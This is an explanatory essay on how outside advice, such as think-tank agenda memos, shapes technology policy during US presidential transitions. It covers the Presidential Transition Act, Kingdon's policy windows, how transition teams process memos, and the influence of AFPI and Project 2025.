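# How Outside Advice Shapes Emerging Technology Policy in US Presidential Transitions

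## What is a presidential transition, and why might it open policy to outside advice?

A presidential transition is the period when the team of a president-elect, who has won a US presidential election but not yet taken office, prepares to take over the federal government. It legally runs from the recognised election result to 60 days after the inauguration, but the work starts months before the vote. The team has about eleven weeks between Election Day in early November and the inauguration on 20 January to choose people for several thousand political posts, find out what each department is working on, and decide what to do first.

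Until noon on 20 January, the transition team has no authority over the government, and the civil service and the White House budget office answer to the outgoing president. The team consists of campaign aides, former officials and volunteers, many of them on leave from universities, law firms, companies and think tanks. They need proposals quickly, and many organisations outside government have proposals ready. Some send agenda memos, which set out what an incoming administration should do, often with draft orders attached and the responsible offices named. The legal arrangements for the transition and the political effects of a change of president help determine how much of this advice on cybersecurity, biotechnology and artificial intelligence becomes government policy, and how much of it remains in place when the next president arrives.

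### The law and the calendar

For most of American history, presidents-elect improvised their transitions. Their party paid the bills, and the way information was passed on varied with each handover, as Hogue recounts in *Presidential Transition Act* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide to the law. Congress first provided public money for transitions in the *Presidential Transition Act of 1963*, which became law in March 1964 and allowed up to $900,000 for each one.

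Later Congresses increased the funding and then began providing help earlier. In 1976 they allowed $2 million for the incoming president and $1 million for the outgoing one. In 1988 they raised these amounts to $3.5 million and $1.5 million, with adjustments for inflation. Almost all support came after the election until 2010, when Congress authorised offices and services for candidates before the vote. An amendment in March 2016 added more pre-election help to the act. Another in March 2020 set a deadline for the agreement on government services, required agencies to plan for vacant political posts and extended support past the inauguration. The latest, in December 2022, changed the test for deciding who has won. Congress provided $10.413 million for the 2024–25 transition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024).

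Together, these amendments create a fairly crowded calendar. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, handles most of the administrative work.

| When | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Early May of election year | The president sets up a White House transition coordinating council; each agency names a senior career official to run its side of the handover |
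| Within three business days of the last major-party convention | GSA tells the major-party candidates what services they can have |
| 1 September | GSA and each candidate agree terms for offices, equipment and other services |
| 15 September | Agencies have succession plans for their senior political posts |
| 1 October | The White House and each candidate agree terms for access to agency staff, buildings and documents |
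| 1 November | Agencies have their briefing materials ready |
| Day after the election | Security clearances for transition staff are complete, as far as practicable |
| 20 January | Inauguration |
| Within 30 days of inauguration | The new president's team reports its private transition funding to GSA, which publishes the report |
| 60 days after inauguration | GSA's transition support ends |

The GSA administrator used to have to "ascertain" the apparent winner before a transition team could receive post-election money and office space. In 2020 the administrator, Emily Murphy, did so only on 23 November, nearly three weeks after the vote. Under the 2022 rules, if every other candidate concedes, the remaining one becomes the "apparent successful candidate" without any further finding. If two or more have not conceded five days after the election, GSA offers its services to each of them on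 equal terms. The administrator may then choose one candidate once it is "substantially certain" who will win a majority of the electoral votes, based on certified state results and whether the serious court challenges are over. Regardless of the administrator's judgement, a candidate becomes the sole recipient on winning a majority through final state certifications, through the electors' vote in December or, failing both, through the count in Congress. As GSA explains in *Our role in presidential transitions*, the administrator's affirmative finding is no longer a precondition for help. A disputed result should therefore delay a transition team less than it did in 2020, though no election has yet required GSA to apply the rules for several simultaneous claimants.

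A transition team receives offices, equipment and administrative services under an agreement with the GSA, and access to agencies under a separate agreement with the White House. The White House agreement sets the conditions on which transition staff may enter agencies, question employees and read files, and it must include an ethics plan. The plan must explain how the team will treat lobbyists and foreign agents, and how it will keep members with conflicts of interest off matters that affect them. Every member signs a code of conduct promising to keep non-public information confidential and never to use it for private gain. This promise matters for members who will return to the company or institute that lent them.

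Teams also make an agreement with the Justice Department, because the FBI, which is part of the department, investigates the backgrounds of future officials. The act recommends, but does not require, that the winner submit names for the top national security posts as soon as possible after the election. Investigators must then try to finish before the inauguration. A 2004 law lets candidates submit the names of transition staff before the election, so that those who need classified material can see it in November.

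Once the result is recognised and the terms are settled, the transition team sends agency review teams, also called landing teams, into the departments to report on budgets, programmes and pending decisions. Outgoing officials prepare a classified summary for the president-elect of threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force. Authority passes all at once on 20 January, but many senior appointees arrive later because they need Senate confirmation. In the meantime, career civil servants run large parts of the government under the succession plans from September.

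### What the law leaves to the incoming team

The act places most of its firm duties on the outgoing administration and offers services to the incoming side. GSA provides these services "upon request", and makes the pre-election ones available only after both sides have signed the agreement. Both sets of agreements carry the qualification "to the maximum extent practicable", and the act contains no penalty for a candidate who signs late or not at all.

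A transition team that accepts GSA's services must disclose its private contributions, take no more than $5,000 from any one person or organisation, and publish the names and most recent employers of the people it sends into agencies, along with who is paying for their work. The act does not impose these conditions on a team that turns down the help and raises its own money. Donald Trump's team did roughly this in 2024. It declined GSA's offices and funds, but signed agreements with the White House in late November and the Justice Department in early December.

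Congress wrote almost nothing about outside advice in the Presidential Transition Act. A president-elect may use transition money to hire "experts or consultants or organizations thereof", so paid advice is clearly lawful, and free advice needs no permission. But the act does not require anyone to log, answer or publish the memos that come in. Researchers can therefore trace the people involved and sometimes the money, but they mostly have to trace the advice by comparing what an organisation recommended with what the new government later did.

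### Why a change of president might open a window

The law explains how outsiders get near an incoming government. The standard explanation of why the moment should matter comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon asked why officials take up a subject at one time and ignore it for years before and after. He based his answer on about 250 interviews with federal officials and people close to them, mostly about health and transport policy.

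Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In that model, people look for problems to fit their solutions as often as they look for solutions to their problems. Kingdon reworked it into three streams that develop independently, which Signé (2026) explains for present-day policymakers in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, because of a bad statistic, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event (a sudden crisis or discovery that pushes an issue to the top of the agenda). In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group campaigns and shifts in public mood.

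The streams usually stay separate, but a policy window is a short period in which they can meet, giving a proposal that is already prepared an unusually good chance of adoption. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are advocates, analysts, officials or academics who put time and reputation into a proposal and push it when the chance comes. A window may open because a problem becomes urgent or because politics changes, and a change of administration is the clearest example of the latter.

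Kingdon expected this for several reasons. No other single actor can set the federal agenda as a president can, so a new president matters more than a new committee chair. The top officials in every department change at the same time, and people who got no hearing from the last officials may know the new ones personally. New appointees have little stake in defending what their predecessors did. They also have to choose what to do first, and for a few months everyone around them is asking what that will be. After that, the question matters less because the administration has set its priorities and its officials have commitments to protect. Unlike a cyberattack or an epidemic, an inauguration comes on a known date, so advocates can plan ahead for it.

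Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that officials' attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so somebody needs to produce the solution in advance. This is the argument for writing memos before the election. They add that most policy windows close before anyone has exploited them. Kingdon found that the proposals that survived were technically workable, fitted the values of experts in the field, looked affordable and stood some chance with politicians. A memo with a costed programme and a named office meets more of these tests than a statement of principles does.

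Kingdon's interviews ran from 1976 to 1979 and covered only one change of president, from Gerald Ford to Jimmy Carter, so they are limited evidence for how his theory applies to transitions. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'* (Haacke, 2021) examines the start of the Obama administration, when people who wanted a new American policy towards military-ruled Myanmar had an opportunity to change it. Haacke keeps the idea of policy windows but argues that they vary in size and are harder for entrepreneurs to use than the success stories suggest. Success depends on the advocates' position and contacts, how contested the existing policy already is, what other countries are doing, and which ideas guide the new officials. This is a single case from foreign policy, but the first two conditions apply easily to a memo on AI or biosecurity.

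Attention to a subject does not always lead to action. Signé reports that research beginning with Nikolaos Zahariadis in the 1990s found that the streams have to stay joined well after a subject reaches the agenda. One version distinguishes an "agenda window", when a proposal emerges, from a later "decision window", when party numbers and vetoes determine what happens to it. In a transition, a president-elect's promise to act on a memo belongs to the first window, while a bill that needs sixty votes in the Senate belongs to the second.

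Two further objections concern who benefits. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that many policy areas are controlled for long periods by a "policy monopoly", a settled group that determines how people define the issue and who decides it. Where that group survives the election, a new president may change little. The largest technology companies may also not need to wait for an opening. Signé cites recent work by Khanal and colleagues, who describe these companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" able to define the problem, supply the solution and pay for the lobbying at once.

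The difficulty I would put first, if one must be chosen, is circularity.

Kingdon's theory cannot be proved wrong if every adopted proposal counts as proof that a window was open. Zahariadis and Paul Cairney have tried to give it measurable parts, such as the size and duration of a window and the persistence and access of the entrepreneur, but a fair test for transitions also has to count the memos that had no effect and the proposals that succeeded in the middle of a term. The theory was also built to explain how proposals are adopted, and it explains much less about whether they last. That matters for transitions because the next change of president, four or eight years later, may give the advocates' opponents the same access.

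### What a new president can use

Advice becomes policy only through some official instrument, and six of them account for most technology policy.

- An executive order is a signed presidential directive to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke by signing another.
- An OMB memorandum is an instruction from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, telling agencies how to carry out a policy.
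- A national security memorandum is a presidential directive on defence, intelligence or related matters, sometimes partly classified; presidents keep changing the name of the series.
- An agency rule is a regulation that a department or commission issues under powers Congress has given it, usually after inviting public comment on a draft.
- A budget request is the president's annual proposal for what each programme should receive, which Congress may ignore.
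- A statute is a law passed by Congress; for technology the usual vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence law passed every year.

A president can sign an executive order on the afternoon of the inauguration, while a rule commonly takes a year or more and a statute needs majorities in Congress that the president may not have. The policy tools best suited to a brief window are therefore those that need consent from the fewest people, which also makes them easy for the next president to reverse.

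### Adopted, lasted, reversed, returned

A president signing something that resembles a recommendation is not enough to show that the recommendation succeeded, so it helps to distinguish four outcomes. A recommendation is adopted when its substance appears in an official directive, rule, law or budget. It lasts when officials still perform the function it created after the other party takes over the presidency. It is reversed when a later administration withdraws the measure or stops the work, and it returns when another administration after that takes up the substance again, even under a different name.

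Adoption in this sense does not prove influence, because several organisations may have recommended the same policy, or civil servants may already have drafted it. An order can also stay in force while nobody carries it out, in which case the policy has not lasted.

Suppose a think tank advises a president-elect to create a federal office that tests the software in hospital equipment for security flaws. The new president adopts the recommendation by setting up the office through an executive order. The next president, from the other party, revokes the order and renames the office but keeps the testers at work, so the recommendation has lasted without the order. A third president reverses it by closing the office. After an attack on several hospitals, a fourth president starts the same testing in a different department. The recommendation has returned, though quite possibly no one reread the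 original memo.

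## How does a transition team take in outside advice?

Suppose the think tank that wants a federal office to test hospital software sends its memo to a candidate's transition team in September. The team may have a few dozen members then, but by the eve of the inauguration it can have more than 1,000, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Presidential Transition Guide* (2023). The Partnership, a nonprofit that helps candidates of both parties prepare to govern, has collected working papers from several past teams through its Center for Presidential Transition. Researchers can use these papers and team members' later accounts to trace a memo most of the way from the inbox to a decision.

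### The public entrance

Listening sessions are probably the weakest way for outsiders to advise a transition team, although they are the most visible. In 2016 Donald Trump's team set up an office to meet businesses, associations and interest groups. Mike Pence, the vice president-elect and chair of the transition, reported in a memo to Trump on the eve of the inauguration that staff had heard the concerns of 1,200 organisations at 28 listening sessions in 22 working days (Pence 2017, *Transition Accomplishments Summary*). The sessions averaged more than 40 organisations each, and eight full-time and four part-time staff ran the whole programme. Farmers, veterans, defence contractors and companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration all had sessions, but there was none specifically for software, cybersecurity or AI. Pence gave no example of a proposal that the team adopted as a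 result.

Barack Obama's team had tried something similar online. At the urging of its technology advisers, it created the Citizen's Briefing Book, a web page where anyone could post an idea and vote on other people's. More than 70,000 people took part and cast half a million votes, according to the Obama-Biden Transition Project's *Inside the Transition* (2009). The result was a single compilation for the new president to read, so most of the ideas had very little chance of going further.

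### What the policy staff do with a memo

A memo has better prospects if it reaches the policy staff, but they have less freedom to choose among ideas than outsiders may assume. In the 2012, 2016 and 2020 teams, the campaign decided what the candidate would promise and the transition staff worked out how to do it. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The 2020-21 Presidential Transition* (2022), Ted Kaufman, a former senator who guided Joe Biden's preparations in 2020, made this division of work one of his four founding rules.

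Mitt Romney's team set out its arrangement in a September 2012 charter for a foreign policy task force, which the Partnership for Public Service reprinted in its guide. The charter provided for a subgroup on cybersecurity. Each subgroup had to write a briefing of about ten pages that restated the candidate's commitments, named the agencies and congressional committees involved, and proposed specific actions such as executive orders or bills. The briefing also had to state whether one department, several departments together, or the president would make each decision. Members could consult outside experts if they kept the team's business confidential. Everything they wrote was a recommendation, and no member could speak for Romney.

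The Romney transition team's list of cybersecurity tasks left some room for outside advice. It called for a national strategy against cyberattacks and the theft of companies' intellectual property, with three components: collaboration between departments, exchange of technical information about attacks, and a "mechanism" for agencies and companies to learn from one another. The list did not specify the mechanism, so a group with a detailed design could have been useful to the subgroup immediately. If a group's proposal matched no campaign promise, it would have had to persuade the campaign first. Romney lost the election, so it is unknown which designs the team would have chosen.

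Trump's 2016 team divided the work in the same way. Fourteen policy teams turned the campaign's promises into plans for the first day, the first 100 days and the first 200 days. About 110 people worked on the plans, with another 90 experts as advisers, and they produced more than 1,200 pages. An outsider among those 90 advisers was much better placed than one who spoke at a listening session, because the advisers helped with the plans themselves.

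### What agency reviewers write down

Agency reviewers approach the same memo by starting with what a department already does. Before the election, they work from public information. The Partnership for Public Service's *Checklist of Agency Review Products* (2016) calls for an executive summary, a strategic briefing paper and a data file on each agency's mission, staff, budget and legal position. After the election, some reviewers enter the agency, ask career officials prepared questions and use the answers to revise the briefings.

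Reviewers collect information and leave policy decisions to others. Even so, the document they produce has a place for ideas. The Obama-Biden Transition Project's *Outline of Agency Review 2-Page Summary Memo* (2008) had four parts:

- an overview of the agency's mission, budget and headcount;
- "offense", meaning the president-elect's commitments and the opportunities to carry them out, including orders to sign, orders to revoke, regulations and bills;
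- "defense", meaning the lawsuits, expiring laws, pending rules and budget problems that the new administration would face in any case;
- senior personnel, including which posts to fill first and which to create or abolish.

The hospital-software proposal could enter under "offense", where the outline specifically allowed for opportunities that the policy groups had identified. It could also enter under "defense" if the reviewers discovered, for example, that the agency had a half-finished rule on medical devices. An outside group may not know when this second route is open, because reviewers learn of many pending decisions only from officials at the agency. The proposal could even appear in the last part of the outline, as a new post.

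Trump's 2016 transition team sent 321 people into 39 agencies. These reviewers wrote two-page summaries covering each agency's budget, its main initiatives, the Obama policies to keep or discard, and proposals the agency might want to pursue under Trump, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Purpose and Process of Agency Review* (2024). Two pages for a whole department leave room for one line, perhaps two, on each proposal. Career officials could probably also suggest their own proposals for the summaries, which outside memos then had to compete with. The team also wrote longer "action plans" that described each agency, listed changes and set a timetable.

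Biden's operation in 2020 was larger, with more than 500 people reviewing 38 agencies. The team made about 3,500 calls, held about 2,200 meetings, and wrote briefings and proposed budgets for almost 100 agencies, including smaller ones. It could not speak to serving officials until GSA recognised Biden's win, but it had prepared for a delay and used the time to interview hundreds of former officials and experts at think tanks, nonprofits and universities. The team therefore heard from outsiders before it heard from serving officials. The Partnership for Public Service regarded these interviews as a partial substitute, since former officials know less than people still doing the job.

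Biden's team created a separate group for technology policy, which earlier transitions had sometimes left to the people who ran the team's computers. DJ Patil, Obama's chief data scientist, led it with Jennifer Anastasoff, a founding member of the US Digital Service, a White House unit that repairs government websites and software. Technologists also joined the agency review teams to judge whether a department could deliver a given programme, partly because of the failed launch of the health insurance site HealthCare.gov in 2013.

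None of these people decided policy. Reviewers and policy staff sent their work to the transition's leaders and then to the president-elect, his chosen chief of staff and the nominees for cabinet posts. The 2020 reviewers briefed eight senior nominees. Staff also drafted executive orders before the inauguration, and Biden signed nine on his first day and a total of 19 by the end of his third day.

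### How Obama's technology group worked

One of the seven policy groups on Obama's transition team covered technology, innovation and government reform. It was to prepare the new administration to carry out the campaign's "Innovation Agenda", which included making government more open, using technology to create jobs, and supporting science. Its four sub-teams dealt with innovation in government, national priorities, science and civil society, according to the Obama-Biden Transition Project's *Policy Working Groups*.

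The team's three leaders were Blair Levin, a telecoms analyst at an investment firm; Sonal Shah, who ran global development work at Google's philanthropic arm; and Julius Genachowski, a technology investor. Levin and Genachowski had both worked in the 1990s at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and broadcasting. *Obama Names Innovation Team* (Mark, 2008) noted the mix of telecoms lawyers, industry executives, academics and former officials among the 32 other members. Many of them were therefore both outside advisers and team members, and could advise the team directly instead of by memo.

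TV Technology's *Obama names FCC review team and technology reform group* reported that law and business professors Susan Crawford and Kevin Werbach led the review of the FCC. A proposal on broadband could therefore go to either their team or the separate technology reform group. The Obama-Biden Transition Team (2008) announced a working group to manage the agency reviews and coordinate them with the staff who handled personnel, policy and the budget.

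Several members went on to run what they had been planning. Genachowski became chairman of the FCC, and Levin led the writing of its national broadband plan. Aneesh Chopra became the first federal chief technology officer and Vivek Kundra the first federal chief information officer. Beth Noveck, a law professor who had written about opening government to public participation, ran the White House's open government initiative. These are good examples of advisers who continued their work in office, but weaker evidence that outside advice changed Obama's mind, because he had already promised most of this during the campaign.

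### The 2024–25 transition

In 2024 Trump's team relied more heavily on outside plans than Obama's or Biden's had, and fewer people stood between the plans' authors and the decisions. *The 2024-25 Presidential Transition* (Monti, Blachman and Haddad, 2025), from the Partnership's transition centre, gives the fullest account. It draws on press reports and the recollections of Trump and Harris transition members, Biden's White House staff and career officials.

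Candidates usually choose the leaders of their formal transition team in the spring, but Trump did not name his two co-chairs until 16 August. They were Howard Lutnick, who ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, and Linda McMahon, who had served in Trump's first cabinet. McMahon also chaired the board of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that former Trump officials founded in 2021.

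Trump's transition team also entered the agencies late. It did not reach an agreement with the White House until 26 November, and reviewers began arriving in mid-December, so they lost about six weeks of contact with career officials. The FBI could not start background checks until the team reached an agreement with the Justice Department on 4 December, and members without a clearance from an earlier job could not attend classified briefings. Without GSA's computer systems, the team wrote from several private email domains, so officials struggled to tell real requests from false ones. Some agencies were also visited by people who were not on the approved list of reviewers and said they were from the "Department of Government Efficiency", Trump's planned cost-cutting operation.

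A small circle made the decisions, mostly at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home and club in Florida. It included McMahon, Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the incoming chief of staff. They chose trusted aides, who chose aides of their own, mainly for their loyalty and communication skills. This structure was meant to prevent leaks and speed up decisions. Ordinary members could see little of what other parts of the team were doing, so an outside group that knew only a volunteer on an agency team probably had little access to the people making decisions.

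The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) started its own transition project in June 2022, more than two years before the vote. *The America First Transition Project Introduction* describes more than 30 teams, led by former cabinet secretaries, deputy secretaries, general counsels and other senior officials, that were writing an action plan for every department. Each plan would cover the key posts, the budget and the administrative steps new leaders would need to take control. The teams drew on hundreds of interviews with former officials. The institute had begun drafting more than 50 executive orders, with another 100 in development, and by the autumn of 2024 it had nearly 300 ready, according to a New York Times report cited in Raw Story's *MAGA think tank's Trump transition plan goes 'further' than Project 2025*.

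AFPI staff then passed the plans to members of the transition team, and Monti and colleagues found that many of those members had written the plans themselves before joining. The usual stages, in which a stranger reads a memo, matches it to a promise and argues for it, mostly disappeared. By May 2025 at least 73 AFPI alumni were working in the administration, a figure the institute announced at its own policy summit, according to Wikipedia's *America First Policy Institute*. The figure doesn't show how senior they were, although the America First Policy Institute lists several cabinet members among its former leaders, including McMahon, Attorney General Pam Bondi and Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary.

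### Why the institute outranked Project 2025

Project 2025 was much better known. The Heritage Foundation, an older conservative think tank, published it as a policy manual for the next conservative president, and many veterans of the first Trump administration helped write it. Its fame made it a liability to Trump, the candidate it was meant to help. Kamala Harris's campaign ran advertisements tying him to it, and he claimed to know "nothing about Project 2025", as *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025) notes.

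AFPI kept its plans out of the news for longer. Politico reported, in a story that Common Dreams summarised, that Rollins, then AFPI's chief executive, had discussed them with Trump. When Trump made McMahon co-chair, the institute gained the kind of role Heritage had spent two years trying to get, according to E&E News' *Inside the other think tank orbiting Trump world*. These circumstances help explain why the Center for Presidential Transition concluded that AFPI's project influenced the transition much more than Project 2025 did. AFPI's people were inside the formal team and were handling their own plans.

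The judgement seems right for the transition, but I would not extend it to the whole administration. The centre did not compare the two sets of plans line by line with what the government later did, and it reported that Heritage and a third group, the Center for Renewing America, also supplied policies and staff. Russ Vought, who helped to write Project 2025, became director of the White House budget office, where he could affect every agency. In *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, a campaign group critical of all these organisations, counted 27 senior officials from AFPI, 17 who had contributed to Project 2025's policy plan and eight from Heritage. If the last two groups do not overlap, they total 25, nearly as many as AFPI.

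### Do people carry advice better than papers?

Washington has a saying for this, "personnel is policy". A Republican operative repeated it to reporters about Trump's first transition, in a story that PBS carried. Biden's transition provides some of the best evidence for it. Members of his policy teams complained that much of their work never reached the White House or agency officials who took office in January 2021. Some papers were exploratory or sensitive, some raised worries about public-records law, and some got lost, so new officials started from nothing. Think tank papers are unlikely to fare better.

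Cecilia Muñoz, who led Biden's agency review, recruited reviewers who looked likely to get jobs in the administration, so that they would bring their knowledge with them. Reviewers often become appointees, but not always in the agency they reviewed. An expert on one department's computer systems may end up in another department.

The nonprofit Tech Talent Project has tried to supply both advice and people. In 2020 it published memos on technology for nine agencies, with contributions from more than 80 experts from both parties, and it also recruited and coached technologists for government posts. Patil was among the contributors, so a Democratic transition also had a memo contributor in a leading position on the team that would use such advice. The organisation's *Federal transitions* points to Ann Lewis, who went on to lead the General Services Administration's technology unit, and Marcela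 Escobar-Alava, who became chief information officer at the Social Security Administration. It argues that memos without people "are just lists of best practices". The organisation has an interest in making that argument because it is looking for funders for its 2028 effort. *Federal transitions* does not show which of the memos' recommendations the two women carried out.

AI is the clearest case against the saying. In July 2024, AFPI employees were involved in drafting an executive order on AI, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). The draft proposed large military technology projects, an immediate review of "burdensome" regulations, and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models. AFPI said the draft was not its official position. Six months later, AFPI alumni held posts across the government, and the administration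 quickly put its plans on immigration, trade and tax into effect.

AI policy, however, came largely from the venture capitalist David Sacks, the former Scale AI executive Michael Kratsios, and Sriram Krishnan, formerly of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development* described their role in November 2025, when AFPI was starting a $10 million programme to develop AI policies that would favour workers. Half a dozen cabinet secretaries had ties to the institute, but on AI it was still an outside group trying to get a hearing. Its former leaders ran departments such as agriculture and education, which had no particular say over AI. Some of what the White House did on regulation resembled the 2024 draft, but the technology investors around Trump wanted much the same thing, so the resemblance is weak evidence that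 the draft influenced policy.

Outside groups can also lose their access suddenly. Chris Christie, then governor of New Jersey, ran Trump's first transition until three days after the 2016 election, when Trump replaced him with Pence. Several of Christie's associates were gone within the week. Pence thanked Christie's team for its preparations, but the Partnership for Public Service described a restart from scratch. Whether or not the team kept that work, an organisation that had spent the summer getting to know Christie's staff now had far fewer contacts on the team.

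Presidents also appoint people who already agree with them, so an appointee who puts an old memo into effect may be doing what the president would have asked for anyway. This may explain AFPI's successes on immigration and trade, since Trump had campaigned on both for years. The lost papers of 2020 are stronger evidence that people matter, because the new officials broadly agreed with the authors and the advice still went missing.

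### Speed and its price

A president whose allies have spent two years writing orders can act very quickly. Early in 2025, Trump issued executive orders at a record rate, which Monti and colleagues traced to think tanks' earlier work. An incoming team rarely has time to write such drafts itself. Outside groups also have time to study what went wrong last time. AFPI and its allies did this systematically, and the Partnership considered it a form of second-term planning that a sitting administration might copy.

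Outsiders write without the knowledge of serving officials, who know which computer system is about to fail, which lawsuit would block an order and which programme has quietly changed since the outsiders left government. A transition team can test its plans against that knowledge during agency review, which the late agreements cut to about a month in 2024. In 2020, Trump's appointees limited the help that White House budget staff could give Biden's team. Martha Coven, who led the review of the budget office, said that this "effectively blocked our team elsewhere too", because the office handles every department's spending and rules. Biden's full budget came out late, on 28 May 2021, and his officials blamed the lack of cooperation for much of the delay.

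In 2024, many of Trump's reviewers had served in the agencies they were reviewing, knew the career staff and asked well-informed questions. But their inside knowledge dated from January 2021 at the latest, a gap that matters more for technology than for most subjects. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department only in late 2023, so veterans of Trump's first term who wanted to advise on its future had never worked there.

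## What becomes of agenda memos written for a new president?

The most famous agenda memo, the Heritage Foundation's *Mandate for Leadership*, was far too long for anyone on a transition team to read through. Released soon after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, it filled 20 volumes and 3,000 pages with more than 2,000 recommendations, according to *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank* (White, 1981). Its length did less harm than it might have because separate groups covered separate departments, so a new official needed only one part. Reagan gave copies to his whole cabinet. His budget director, David Stockman, said it had helped the administration "hit the ground running" (Education Week, 1981). A shortened paperback, still 1,093 pages long, reached The Washington Post's bestseller list.

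Heritage repeated the exercise for later presidents. In 2016 it made about 334 recommendations in five publications. The next edition, known as Project 2025, came out in April 2023 and covered more than 30 agencies in 920 pages, according to *One Year of Project 2025* by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that opposes the plan. Other think tanks have done similar work with less publicity. In Michigan Public's *Trump has rolled out many of the Project 2025 policies* (2026), Tevi Troy, a presidential historian who worked for George W. Bush, pointed to the Hoover Institution's influence on Bush's administration and the Center for American Progress's influence on Obama's.

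Most transition reports go unused, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Project 2025 at 100 Days*. The center gave no count, but the claim is easy to believe because Biden's own policy teams lost papers in 2021. The center thought Project 2025 was an exception partly because its detailed instructions for carrying out each proposal made radical changes look achievable.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said that he and the other Democratic state attorneys general had studied the plan and prepared a response to every action it proposed. Lawsuits that he filed or joined have since blocked several of Trump's policies. Publishing a detailed memo therefore also helps opponents prepare, a risk that the America First Policy Institute reduced by keeping its draft orders private.

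### What technology groups put in their memos

Technology groups usually write shorter memos, and these vary in how much work they leave to officials. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank focused on technological competition with China, wrote a series of them for Trump's second term. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* makes 13 foreign policy recommendations, several of which specify an office to create. One is a commission of technologists to advise the secretary of state. Another is an under-secretariat, identified by the letter "Q", that would bring together the State Department's work on export controls, investment and cyber policy.

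The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, sent the same transition team 29 requests on AI, digital policy, education and innovation, most of them two or three sentences long (SIIA, 2024). It was most precise about the rules it wanted removed. It asked the new president to have the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, rescind its rule against clauses that stop workers from joining a competitor. It also made requests that a president can grant by doing nothing, such as keeping existing copyright law, the chief AI officers in federal agencies and a programme that subsidises internet connections for schools.

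Tech Talent Project's *Memos for a Tech Transition* (2020) was written for agency reviewers and went to both campaigns that September. Each agency brief listed actions for the first 200 days and the posts that needed technical expertise. Companion memos suggested people to consult and questions to ask officials. One recommendation was to audit the security ratings of government systems, because agencies often rate unclassified systems too high and then struggle to adopt modern software for them. A reviewer could copy this recommendation almost directly into a two-page agency summary.

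Civil liberties groups have tended to address Congress as well. On inauguration day in 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends privacy and free expression online, gave administration officials and members of Congress a 64-page memo covering topics from face recognition to patents (EFF 2025). It had sent a similar memo to Biden's team in November 2020. The 2025 memo came too late for the transition, since Trump's staff had by then prepared the orders he signed that afternoon, but it could still reach new appointees and congressional staff. Ten privacy, civil rights and consumer groups planned more around the calendar in 2020, sorting their advice into executive actions for the first day, actions for the first 100 days, and legislation, according to U.S. PIRG's *Memo To Transition Team on Privacy and Digital Rights*.

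The Federation of American Scientists runs a standing memo-writing programme, the Day One Project, which collects short proposals from researchers and other specialists outside government. The federation also publishes advice between elections. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) concerns an executive order that Trump signed four months earlier.

*Tech Policy Recommendations for the Next Administration* (Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lenard, 2024) is one of the vaguer memos. Much of its seven pages is devoted to principles such as "Measure First, Act Purposefully". It recommends ensuring that antitrust enforcement does not slow AI innovation, which almost any administration could say it had done. It is more specific on immigration, recommending far more H-1B visas for skilled workers because the cap covered only about a fifth of approved applicants.

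SCSP, SIIA and Wallsten and colleagues all left out the cost of their proposals and the text of an order or bill, both of which a new official would need. SCSP, for example, wanted a new career service for national security staff. It compared the change to the Goldwater-Nichols Act, the 1986 law that made the armed services work more closely together, but did not draft a bill. Drafting takes time and legal skill, and many small groups probably cannot afford to do it for proposals that no one may read.

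### Who counts the adopted recommendations?

Heritage began grading the Reagan administration in its first year. In a draft report from late 1981, it found that the administration had acted on 17 of the 29 recommendations Heritage had made for the Education Department, a score of 58%. It gave other departments lower marks and praised the White House budget office most.

Heritage's overall figure for Reagan has varied since then. Its president, Kay James, said in 2020 that the administration had adopted "nearly half" of the recommendations in its first year (Heritage Foundation), and The Washington Times (2018) put the share at 49%. The Heritage Foundation's *Reagan and Heritage* gives a higher figure of nearly two-thirds, but that counts everything the administration "adopted or attempted" and is not limited to the first year.

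Heritage announced that Trump had "embraced" 64% of its 334 recommendations, or about 214, in his first year. It counted a proposal if it was in the president's budget request, if an agency had put it into effect through guidance, or if it was "under consideration" (Heritage Foundation). The staff who did the counting had also spent months meeting officials to argue for the recommendations, so they were partly judging the results of their own lobbying. Trump then tweeted that "64% of the Trump Agenda is already done" (reproduced by Heritage Foundation), although the figure measured Heritage's recommendations and included some that were still under consideration.

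Budget requests are an even weaker measure because Congress may ignore them. Boccia and Eid (2018) reported in *Trump Budget Embraces Numerous Conservative Reforms* that Trump's budget "fully or partially" included 53% of Heritage's 142 proposals for saving money.

Critics have made most of the counts of how much of Project 2025 has been carried out. The Center for Progressive Reform and another advocacy group, Governing for Impact, identified 532 recommended actions and judged that the administration had started or finished 283 of them, or 53%, within 12 months. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Project 2025 Executive Action Tracker* covers only domestic actions that the executive branch could take without Congress, at 20 agencies.

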